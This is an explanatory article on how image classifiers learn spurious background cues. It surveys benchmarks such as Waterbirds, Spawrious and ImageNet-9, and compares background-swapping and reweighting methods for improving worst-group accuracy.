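# Breaking Object–Context Correlations in Training Data as a Route to Robustness

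## What is a contextual shortcut, and how is reliance on it measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "camel", to a photograph. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on many labelled photographs, adjusting the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. Most photographs of cows also show grass and most photographs of camels also show sand, so a network can tell the two apart by the ground alone. Borji (2021) notes in *Contemplating real-world object classification* that such a network does well in training but then mislabels a cow standing on sand. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes real networks that misclassify cows on a beach and one that labels an empty green hillside a "herd of grazing sheep".

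Context is everything in the input other than the object to be recognised, including the background and any other objects. A contextual shortcut is a rule that predicts the label from context because the two occur together in the training data. The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but need not hold in use. The shape of the cow's head is a core feature, a property of the object itself that determines the label.

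### Why ordinary training learns the setting

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data,

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. Nothing in the formula depends on which part of the image produced the answer. Suppose 95 of every 100 cow pictures show grass and 95 of every 100 camel pictures show sand. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" then gets 95% of the training set right before the network has learned anything about animals, and the exceptions make up only 5% of the average. A large network can also memorise the exceptions one by one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks that fitted essentially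 every training image, rare pairings included, and still failed on many new images with the same rare pairings.

A cow's shape predicts the label "cow" better than grass does, but a network may still rely on the grass because ease of learning matters as well as predictive power. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), describes a simplicity bias: deep networks tend to rely on simple patterns rather than intricate ones even when both predict the label equally well. This bias makes backgrounds likely shortcuts, since they tend to have simple features and often fill most of the frame (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*). *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) argues that three quantities determine how much a shortcut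 matters: how often label and context coincide, how easily the network learns the context, and how hard the object is to learn. Consistent with this account, its experiments on bird photographs found that adding noise to the backgrounds weakened the effect of the correlation, while adding noise to the birds strengthened it.

A conventional test will not reveal a contextual shortcut, because researchers normally split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. If cows appear on grass in one set, they appear on grass in the other. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to separate stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with that layout but fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned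 location and ignored shape. The same article describes a pneumonia classifier that performed well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove these shortcuts, because the new images reflect the same habits of photography.

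### When context does harm

Whether a link between context and label is a fault depends on where the classifier will be used. Grass is a spurious cue for cows if the classifier will also see cows on beaches, but it stays informative for a camera fixed above one pasture, and may be the best evidence available when the animal is blurred or far away. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, estimate that a standard network needs the background to classify about 35% of their test images correctly. People use backgrounds too. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, therefore reserve the word "harmful" for a spurious feature that can make a classifier predict a class when no object of that class is in the image.

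Reliance on context can also be harmless in every ordinary test and still leave a network open to manipulation. If the photographs in use keep pairing cows with grass, the shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy until someone chooses the background deliberately. Xiao and colleagues did this and, for 87.5% of the objects they cut out, found at least one background that made the network output the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

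"Robust" has two meanings, and a method can achieve one without the other. A model is robust to distribution shift if it stays accurate on data that differ from its training data (from a new landscape, camera or hospital, for example) when nobody has chosen the differences to cause mistakes. It is robust to attack if it stays accurate even when an adversary has chosen them for that purpose. The natural score for a shift is the average over the new data, while for an attack it is the result on the worst input the adversary is allowed to produce.

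Two types of attack matter most here. In a norm-bounded attack the adversary adds a small change $\delta$ to the whole input and solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y),$$

where the norm and the limit $\epsilon$ fix what counts as small. Under the commonly used $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$, often too little for a person to notice. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss; projected gradient descent takes several and pulls the result back inside the limit after each. An adversarial patch is a visible region of optimised pixels, for instance a printed sticker, limited in area but not in strength. The patch can sit beside the object and leave it untouched, which makes it an attack through context. A norm-bounded change covers the object too, so even a classifier that ignored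 backgrounds completely would remain exposed to it.

### Test sets with controlled backgrounds

The most widely used benchmark is Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs along hand-drawn outlines and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset, with ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background. This gives 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The two mismatched groups are the minority groups. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water.

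The standard score is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it classifies least accurately. Suppose a model correctly classifies 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, but its average accuracy is 96.9% when the groups are weighted by their sizes in the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues do. With ordinary training, their actual model scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

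That 60% baseline varies widely with training settings. In the same experiments, ordinary training scored 21.3% on the worst group with a strong penalty on large parameters and 6.7% when training stopped after one pass through the data, while average accuracy never fell below 93%. Roder and Schweighofer report a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% with ordinary training and the same type of network. A remedy's gain on Waterbirds therefore means little unless the same team trained the baseline under the same settings.

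Newer and much larger models can also do badly on this dataset. Without training on it, the image-text model CLIP reached 31.5% accuracy on the worst group, the segmentation model SAM 3 reached 38.0%, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background. These figures probably overstate the role of background, because the models also have to guess the dataset's definition of a waterbird, which excludes kingfishers, for example.

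Lynch and colleagues object that Waterbirds has become too easy, since a method that optimises for the worst group already reaches 90.5%, and that with only two classes a model can often guess correctly by chance. Their replacement, Spawrious, has about 152,000 images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain, snow). They generated the images with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion and used a captioning model to discard those without a visible dog. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background. In the hardest variant, 97% of the bulldog images in one training subset and 87% in another show the jungle, and the rest show beaches. At test time bulldogs appear only on mountains, which were the usual background for dachshunds in training. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds, the other two breeds share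 two others, and the pairs swap backgrounds at test time. With a small network, ordinary training scored between 66% and 72% on the one-to-one variants and 47% on the hardest many-to-many one.

Spawrious gives exact control over the correlation, and its dogs have no cut edges. But every image comes from one generator, and a caption containing the word "dog" doesn't confirm the breed. Lynch and colleagues also based the difficulty levels on how badly ordinary training did, not on theory.

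ImageNet-9 separates object from background more finely. Xiao and colleagues grouped part of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled web photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect. They then cut out the objects with a segmentation algorithm and recombined them:

- Only-FG keeps the object and makes everything else black.
- Mixed-Same puts the object on a background from another image of its own class.
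- Mixed-Rand takes the background from a random class.
- Mixed-Next always takes it from the next class in the list, so the background points consistently to one wrong answer.

Further variants contain only backgrounds. Networks trained on those still classified 40–50% of the images correctly, where guessing would give 11%.

The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. A ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, pre-trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 points. The same architecture trained only on the images of the nine classes scored 89.9% and 75.6%, a gap of 14.3 points. Using Mixed-Same as the reference helps separate the effect of misleading backgrounds from the effect of editing the images. The pre-trained network scored 96.2% on the original photographs, so its accuracy fell by 13.9 points even when an object's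 new background came from its own class. Rough edges, poor cut-outs and odd placement presumably account for much of that drop. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would have attributed the whole 19.9-point drop to misleading backgrounds.

Subtracting Mixed-Same cancels these artefacts only within a single model, so it doesn't make two models comparable if one of them trained on pasted images. Waterbirds and the Mixed variants consist of objects pasted onto backgrounds from other images, as do the training images of methods that replace backgrounds. A model trained with such a method has already seen hard edges and mismatched lighting, so some of its advantage in raw accuracy may come from familiarity with these artefacts rather than from relying on the object.

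### Photographs taken to order

To build *ObjectNet* without pasting objects into images, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph household objects at home. An app assigned each photographer one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object. Of about 96,000 pictures, 50,000 passed the checks. They cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those shared classes, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40–45 points lower than on ImageNet itself.

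It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from context, because setting, angle and rotation all change at once. Barbu and colleagues report a 15-point difference between the best and worst rooms, but they ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging, which produces a difference even if the room has no effect. With roughly 40 pictures per class and room and an accuracy near 30%, chance alone would put the best and worst of four rooms about 15 points apart, or slightly less after accounting for some classes being easier than others. The reported difference is therefore weak evidence that background matters.

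Clutter seems to lower accuracy on ObjectNet, whose scenes often contain several objects, whereas ImageNet pictures mostly show one. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 ObjectNet pictures of the classes the two datasets share, and ran the networks on the boxed regions alone. Accuracy was 10–15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had published, and 20–30 points higher than in Borji's own runs on full images. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Cropping also enlarges the object, so the gain doesn't come from removing clutter alone, and accuracy remained well below that on ImageNet. ObjectNet is a good check on whether a method helps with real photographs, but a low score on it doesn't show that a network relies on a contextual shortcut.

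### Locating reliance inside an image

Another approach leaves the scene in place and damages one part of it. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures and added random noise either to the object or to everything around it. Writing $a_{fg}$ for accuracy with a noisy foreground, $a_{bg}$ for accuracy with a noisy background and $\bar a$ for the mean of the two, they define relative foreground sensitivity as

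$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible at that mean, so the score runs from −1 to 1 and can be compared across models that tolerate noise to different degrees. A model with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under foreground noise scores 0.20 / 0.60, or about 0.33. Most models depended more on the object than on its surroundings, but for ships and birds, background noise often reduced accuracy more than foreground noise. The test needs no pasted images. However, it shows only that a model uses the background, not that doing so is a mistake. A ship classifier that depends on water loses accuracy under this noise even if every ship it has to classify is afloat. Noise also only weakens the evidence in a region, whereas in an image of a cow on sand, the background is evidence for the wrong answer.

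A 2026 method looks for the responsible region itself. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, work with vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a separate unit, or token. A standard model of this kind turns one image into 196 tokens. The method deletes one token at a time and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls, $z_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$. Because a transformer accepts a shorter list of tokens, the deleted patch is simply absent. Other networks need a black or blurred square in its place, and the square can itself disturb the prediction. Kang and colleagues then compare the tokens inside and outside the box that human annotators drew around the object:

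$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \in \text{outside}} z_k}{\max_{k \in \text{inside}} z_k}.$$

M-TSI is the largest change in confidence caused by any patch outside the object's box, divided by the largest change caused by any patch inside it. If those changes are 0.06 and 0.04, M-TSI is 1.5. A value above 1 means that the most influential patch lay outside the object. A companion index, A-TSI, uses averages instead of maxima.

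Kang and colleagues compared three models with the same architecture on 26,317 ImageNet images that all three classified correctly. Mean M-TSI was 0.64 for the model trained on labels, 0.68 for one trained to reconstruct hidden patches (MAE), and 0.35 for one trained without labels to match the outputs of a second network (DINO). Since the architecture was the same, the training method accounts for the difference. They also conclude that misclassified images depend more on regions outside the object. Their figures support this for small objects, where the label-trained model's M-TSI rises from 0.88 on correctly classified images to 1.63 on misclassified ones. For objects that fill more than about 40% of the frame, M-TSI is lower on misclassified images in two of the three models, and A-TSI is slightly lower on misclassified images in the same two.

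The method is good at finding compact cues. It picked out watermarks, the people in sports pictures, and, in mammograms, tissue outside the breast. Some high scores reflect problems with the labels instead. "Space bar" has one of the highest scores of any class, largely because its pictures are nearly identical to those of "typewriter keyboard" and the box covers only one key. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the index against known spurious correlations. Deleting one patch at a time can also miss reliance on a large background, as in the case of the cow. A meadow covers dozens of patches, and removing any one of them leaves the others to supply the same evidence, so strong reliance on grass could produce a low score.

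### Whether the instruments agree

They often do not. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 training methods across several benchmarks and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of natural photographs sorted by setting. Across all methods, the scores on the two were negatively correlated. To explain this they measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation,

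$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{ordinary model})},$$

where the reweighted model is the same network trained with extra weight on small groups. A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot on the worst group. Waterbirds has a $K$ of 1.32 and NICO++ one of −0.47, so the second is hard for reasons that have little to do with shortcuts.

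Bell and colleagues propose three checks for a benchmark: ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with similar $K$ should rank methods alike. ImageNet-9, with a $K$ of −0.01, fails all three. Because they scored it by worst-group accuracy rather than by the background gap, the result counts against using ImageNet-9 to rank remedies by their worst group, but the gap can still measure how much a model depends on backgrounds. They advise anyone choosing a remedy to compute $K$ for their own task and trust the benchmark with the closest value.

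## How does replacing backgrounds break the link between context and label?

Background replacement means cutting an object out of its photograph and pasting it onto another background while keeping its label. If the new background is chosen independently of the label, it carries no information about the label, so a rule such as "water means waterbird" no longer lowers the training loss. How well this works in practice depends largely on the mask, the outline that separates object from background.

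Roder and Schweighofer published a version called Automated Background Swapping in June 2026. It needs no background labels and only a few hundred hand-marked images. They also tested it on training sets in which every object appears on its usual background.

### From photograph to composite

The first stage takes every training image apart. A detector network receives an image $x$ and outputs a mask $m$, a grid with 1 for each pixel of the object and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying pixel by pixel (written $\odot$) gives

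$$x_{fg} = x \odot m, \qquad x_{bg} = x \odot (1-m).$$

Removing the object leaves a hole in the background, which a generator network fills with plausible water or foliage. This produces a collection of foregrounds, each with its class label, and a collection of complete backgrounds, each with the class of the picture it came from.

The second stage trains the classifier. For each training example the algorithm carries out five steps:

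1. Draw a foreground at random, together with its label $y$.
2. Draw a class $y'$ at random, with equal chances for all classes and regardless of $y$.
3. Draw a background from the pictures of class $y'$.
4. Rotate, resize and shift the foreground, then paste it onto the background.
5. Update the classifier on the composite, with $y$ as the correct answer.

In the algorithm's general form, step 2 draws a type of background, such as water or land. This requires a background label for every training image, so Roder and Schweighofer draw a class instead. If 95% of waterbird pictures show water, a background from a waterbird picture is nearly always water. The stronger the spurious correlation, the better this substitute works. The procedure does not match objects to scenes, so a gull may end up in a bamboo forest. Restricting the draw to plausible backgrounds could bring back part of the correlation.

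The classifier trains only on composites and classifies whole, unedited images at test time. Classifying only the cut-out object then would require a reliable mask for every new image and slow down each prediction.

Most of the human work is in making the masks. The detector is a small network that divides an image into a 16-by-16 grid and estimates how likely each cell is to contain part of the object. To train it for Waterbirds, one person marked the bird cells in 287 images, about 6% of the training set, in a little over four hours. Roder and Schweighofer then apply two cut-offs to the detector's estimates. For the foreground, they keep only cells that very likely show the object, so that the water around a waterbird is left out. For the background, they remove even uncertain cells, because a leftover wing could lead the generator to add another bird.

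Other methods automate these steps differently. *ForAug* (2025) generates several candidate masks per image, using a broader category name as the prompt ("horse" for the class "sorrel"), and keeps the one with the highest quality score. It stores the cut-outs and infilled backgrounds once and recombines them during training. One variant of *Bg-Mix* (2026), a method for electron microscope images, avoids infilling by taking the largest square without objects and enlarging it to the size of the image.

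### The arithmetic on Waterbirds

In the Waterbirds training set of 4,795 images, 184 of the 3,682 landbirds (5.0%) and 1,057 of the 1,113 waterbirds (95.0%) have water backgrounds. A network that used only the background could classify 95% of these images correctly.

Suppose the algorithm draws each new background from the whole collection, with equal chances for every picture. The chance of drawing water is then

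$$P(\text{water}) = \frac{184 + 1057}{4795} \approx 26\%,$$

and it is the same for a landbird as for a waterbird. Drawing a class first gives

$$P(\text{water}) = \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{184}{3682} + \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{1057}{1113} \approx \tfrac12(5\%) + \tfrac12(95\%) = 50\%,$$

again for both kinds of bird. The foregrounds keep their original proportions, so the four groups make up these shares of the training examples:

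| | Original images | Draw from all backgrounds | Draw a class first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 56.9% | 38.4% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 19.9% | 38.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 17.2% | 11.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 6.0% | 11.6% |
| Waterbirds among all pictures with water | 85.2% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Waterbirds among all pictures with land | 1.6% | 23.2% | 23.2% |

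The last two rows show why the shortcut stops working. In the original images, water raises the probability of "waterbird" from 1.6% to 85.2%. After either kind of draw, the probability is 23.2% on any background, which is the share of waterbirds in the dataset. A network that ignores the bird can then do no better than answering "landbird" every time, which is correct for 76.8% of images.

The share of birds shown against water, whether 26% or 50%, should matter much less than whether it is the same for both classes, and the experiments support this. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0% when drawing a class first, 93.1% when drawing from all backgrounds, and 93.8% when drawing by the true background type. With the two minority groups missing from training, the accuracies were 92.2%, 91.7% and 92.2%, in the same order. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated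 runs.

Replacing backgrounds breaks the link even without the minority groups. If the training set had only the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 1,057 waterbirds on water, background and label would match perfectly. Drawing new backgrounds at random from the whole set would still put water behind 23% of both kinds of bird, and drawing a class first, then a background from that class, would put it behind half. The composites would then include landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which no original training photograph shows.

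### Waterbirds with and without minority groups

Roder and Schweighofer ran each method five times on both versions of the dataset, using a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. Three of the competing methods use reweighting, which gives more influence to examples that ordinary training neglects. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) trains a network normally, then retrains only its last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) also retrains the last layer, but gives more weight to images on which the first model did badly, so it needs no group labels. The competing method most similar to background swapping comes from *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam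 and Goldenberg, 2021), and also uses masks to edit images.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | With minority groups | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Automated Background Swapping | 93.0% | 92.2% |

With minority groups in the training set, background swapping beats the best reweighting method by 2.3 points. Part of that lead may come from the experimental set-up. Roder and Schweighofer stopped training every method except AFR when overall validation accuracy peaked, whereas Sagawa and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy on the worst group. Published results for Group DRO on this dataset reach about 90%, well above the 82.2% here. So reweighting may do nearly as well as background swapping if a few dozen mismatched examples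 are available, together with labels that identify them.

Without the minority groups, ordinary training loses more than 40 points, and all three reweighting methods score below it. Adding mixup and CutMix to ordinary training didn't help either. Background swapping loses 0.8 points. Its average test accuracy is 95.1%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training, so it improves the worst group without lowering accuracy on the others.

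Familiarity with cut edges is an unlikely explanation for this lead, since all the methods trained on the pasted birds of Waterbirds.

For the results without minority groups, Roder and Schweighofer reused settings, such as the learning rate, that they had chosen on the version of the dataset that includes those groups, with worst-group accuracy as one of the criteria. Someone whose data contained no mismatched examples could not have tuned this way. The competing methods were tuned the same way, so the comparison between methods remains valid.

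### Why reweighting needs examples that break the correlation

Reweighting tries to estimate the loss on a balanced test set from an unbalanced training set. If $g$ stands for a group, the identity behind it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell] = \sum_g p_{\text{train}}(g)\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(g)}{p_{\text{train}}(g)}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid g],$$

where the fraction is the weight for each example of the group. On the full Waterbirds set, giving the four groups equal influence means multiplying the loss on each of the 56 waterbirds on land by about 21. That is a lot to ask of 56 pictures, but it can be done. If there are none, $p_{\text{train}}(g)$ is zero, the weight is undefined, and no other weight can make up for the missing term. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, make this point about importance weighting in general.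 They also built a test from photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects, in which certain pairings of shape and colour appear only at test time. Most existing methods failed to improve on ordinary training there.

Group DRO has a similar difficulty. It minimises the highest loss among the groups in the training data, and when those are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, a classifier that uses only the background has almost no loss on either. AFR and similar methods look for examples that the first model gets wrong, but a model that relies on the background gets them all right. The training data do not distinguish between classifying by bird and classifying by background. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) reports that combining independently trained networks didn't help on Waterbirds when bird and background were completely correlated, with a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%.

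A partial gap in the data is less serious than a complete one. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, removed one Waterbirds group at a time from training and validation and averaged the results over the four choices. Group DRO fell from 87.3% with all groups present to 42.3%, slightly below ordinary training at 43.0%. Their own method fell only from 86.0% to 78.7%. It assumes that the log-probability of an image is a sum of one term for the bird and one for the background, apart from a normalising constant. Each group can then be written as a list of zeros and ones in the order waterbird, landbird, water, land, and the missing group follows from the other three:

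$$\underbrace{(1,0,0,1)}_{\text{waterbird, land}} = \underbrace{(0,1,0,1)}_{\text{landbird, land}} - \underbrace{(0,1,1,0)}_{\text{landbird, water}} + \underbrace{(1,0,1,0)}_{\text{waterbird, water}}.$$

The weights 1, −1 and 1 add up to one. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, a group is recoverable if and only if it equals a combination of the observed groups whose weights add up to one.

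Combining only two groups, "waterbird on water" and "landbird on land", cannot separate the bird from its background. If the entries represent waterbird, landbird, water and land, any combination whose weights add up to one has the form $(\alpha, 1-\alpha, \alpha, 1-\alpha)$. The entries for "waterbird" and "water" are always equal, so no choice of $\alpha$ produces a waterbird without water. When the correlation is perfect, information beyond the images and their labels is needed to identify which part of the picture should determine the label.

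Masks are one way to supply that information, but there are others. *Diversify and Disambiguate* describes a network with two outputs. Both must fit the training labels, but on unlabelled pictures from a more varied collection their predictions should be as close as possible to statistically independent, so that one output's answer reveals little about the other's. Disagreement alone would not be enough, because an output that always gave the opposite answer would rely on the same features. One output tends to follow the bird and the other the background, and 16 labelled pictures from the new collection are enough to pick the right one. The method reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses a small set of image pairs that show which change should not affect the label. It reports 86.3%, against 56.7% for the best competing method in its comparison. The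 studies differ in their training settings, so these figures don't rank the approaches, but all of the approaches depend on extra information about what to ignore.

### Two losses instead of new scenes

The method of Chang and colleagues uses masks without giving an object a new scene. As Roder and Schweighofer describe it, it makes two edited versions of each training image. A "factual" image keeps the object and fills in everything around it. A "counterfactual" image keeps the background and fills in the place where the object was. The training loss then has three parts,

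$$L = L_{\text{original}} + L_{\text{factual}} + L_{\text{counterfactual}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss on the unedited image. The factual term falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct class when only the object is left, and the counterfactual term falls as it assigns less probability to that class when the object is removed. For an image of a waterbird on a lake, the network should predict "waterbird" from the bird alone but not from the empty lake.

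Roder and Schweighofer implemented this with exact outlines of every bird and the same infilling network as their own method. When the minority groups were missing, it did much better than reweighting (79.1%) but scored 13 points lower than background swapping. The gap was wider when a vision transformer replaced the ResNet-50, with this method at 45.5% and background swapping at 89.8%. They did not retune the settings for the transformer, which may have hurt a method with three losses to balance more than a method with one.

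The losses suggest two possible reasons for the gap, neither of which Roder and Schweighofer tested. First, the original images remain in the training set, so relying on water still lowers the first term, and the network is never trained on a bird against a background that suggests the wrong class. Second, the counterfactual term may work poorly with only two classes, because lowering the probability of "waterbird" for an empty lake necessarily raises that of "landbird". If the term is strong enough, the network may learn the shortcut in reverse. With four classes, the probability can spread over the other three, which is consistent with the two methods performing almost equally on most of the four-class tests.

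### Dogs, vehicles and models without task training

The many-to-many variants of Spawrious, the collection of generated dog pictures, have no background that all breeds share, whereas the one-to-one variants include one for a minority of the images. If the account of reweighting is right, Group DRO should help in the one-to-one variants and fail in the others. The worst-group accuracies in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments follow that pattern:

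| Spawrious variant | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Chang and colleagues | Background swapping | CLIP, untrained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 88.9% | 79.6% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 90.3% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
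| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 87.2% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 79.9% |

(The difficulty names for the many-to-many variants follow the dataset's released code, which differs from the article by Lynch and colleagues.)

Group DRO improves on ordinary training in all three one-to-one variants and does slightly worse in all three many-to-many ones. Background swapping gains between 10 and 38 points in every variant except the easiest, where ordinary training already scores 89.1% and leaves little room for improvement. These gains are also harder to achieve than those on Waterbirds in one respect, because the classifier trained on pasted dogs but had to recognise dogs in seamless generated pictures. On the hardest many-to-many variant, background swapping still gets more than a third of the images in the worst group wrong, and its results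 vary by several points from run to run.

Spurious Vehicles, a dataset that Roder and Schweighofer made for the same article, pairs four types of vehicle (sedan, minivan, SUV, pickup truck) with four settings (urban, highway, rural, off-road). An image generator produced 256 pictures of each combination. The pairings follow the many-to-many design of Spawrious. On the worst group, ordinary training scored 9.5% and Group DRO 4.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the networks were systematically wrong. Chang and colleagues' method reached 87.5%. Background swapping reached 87.2% with the trained detector and 90.1% with a detailed mask for every image. The vehicles resemble one another far more than the settings do, which probably makes networks unusually likely to rely on the setting here.

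All three datasets are artificial, and their images show one clear object in front of one clear setting. This suits a method that assumes the label depends on the foreground and the shortcut depends on the background. Bell and colleagues found that high scores on Waterbirds do not guarantee good performance on natural photographs.

The comparison also covers the general-purpose models CLIP, SAM 3 and Qwen3-VL. Their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, without training on the task, ranged from 31.5% to 70.6%. CLIP picks the class name whose numerical representation is closest to the image's. SAM 3 receives the class names as prompts and picks the class for which it marks the largest area. Qwen3-VL answers a written question that includes an instruction to ignore the background. On Spawrious, CLIP scored between 79.6% and 92.4% and beat every specially trained model in three of the six variants.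 Qwen3-VL scored between 72.8% and 85.7%, and SAM 3 between 51.2% and 64.0%.

Roder and Schweighofer attribute the contrast to the models' original training data, which contain huge numbers of dog pictures and presumably no strong link between breed and scenery. Ducks, however, mostly appear on water in web photographs. If this is right, a large model avoids a shortcut when its training data lack it, and size alone is not enough to prevent it. The instruction also matters, since Qwen3-VL performed considerably worse without it.

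### How good the masks and the infilling have to be

Background replacement can work well with coarse object masks, which take less labor than exact outlines. Roder and Schweighofer varied the number of marked images and the fineness of the grid, using Waterbirds without minority groups. Grids of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 cells lowered worst-group accuracy substantially, however many images they marked. Grids finer than 16 by 16 brought modest gains, and only with enough marked images to train the detector on the harder task. The 287 coarse masks of the main experiment therefore come close to the best result with a few hours of work.

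The direction of the errors in a mask matters more than their size. In one experiment, a cell counted as bird if at least a quarter of its pixels belonged to the bird. A generous version required only one bird pixel, and a strict version required every pixel to be bird. The generous masks barely reduced accuracy, but the strict ones reduced it severely, especially on the worst group.

Generous masks carry a rim of the old background into the composite, so a trace of the original correlation survives. But a thin band of water is evidently weak evidence compared with the whole scene. Strict masks cut away part of the bird, perhaps the beak or feet, removing some of the core features the model should use instead of the shortcut. They can also leave pieces of the old bird in the background, so a fragment of a duck may end up in a picture labelled "landbird". When the cut-off is set by hand, it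 is therefore safer to include too much than too little.

The infilling method matters much less. The main experiments used AOT-GAN, an existing network for repairing images. Replacing it with scrambled patches or pixels from the same picture, or with the picture's average colour, lowered worst-group accuracy by about 2 points and average accuracy by about 1. Uniform grey or random noise did somewhat worse.

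A poorly repaired background does little harm because the object and background are drawn independently. A duck-shaped smear reveals which kind of bird used to be in the scene, but the bird now pasted there comes from a separate draw, so the smear adds visual noise without predicting the label. If the algorithm preferred backgrounds from the object's own class, the shape of the smear could become a shortcut.

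### Letting the classifier find its own masks

Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues use no hand-made masks in *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024). They compute an attribution map for a normally trained network, scoring each pixel by its influence on the network's answer. Then they hide the lowest-scoring 20% of the pixels, then 40%, and so on, and record the loss each time. The loss hardly changes while only unimportant pixels are hidden, but rises steeply once the decisive region starts to disappear. The pixels still visible at the point where the loss curve bends, which they call the elbow, form the mask.

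They apply this only to the images with the lowest loss, because in those the network's attention is most clearly concentrated on one part of the picture. Low-loss images also come mostly from the majority groups, where object and background point to the same answer. Each is then paired with a low-loss image $x_j$ of a different class:

$$\hat x = m_i \odot x_i + (1-m_i)\odot(1-m_j)\odot x_j + (1-m_i)\odot m_j \, b.$$

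The first term is the selected part of image $i$, which also provides the label. The second is the unselected part of image $j$, wherever it does not overlap the selected part of image $i$. The third fills any remaining gaps with $b$, the average colour of the current batch of images. This infilling is simple, and the result still looks like a patchwork. If both images come from majority groups, a landbird from the forest now has a lake behind it, so the combination acts as a new minority example. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues then retrain the last layer of the network on the original images and the combinations, with the combinations weighted by a factor $\alpha$. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the method relies on the network having already learned useful features of the object during ordinary training.

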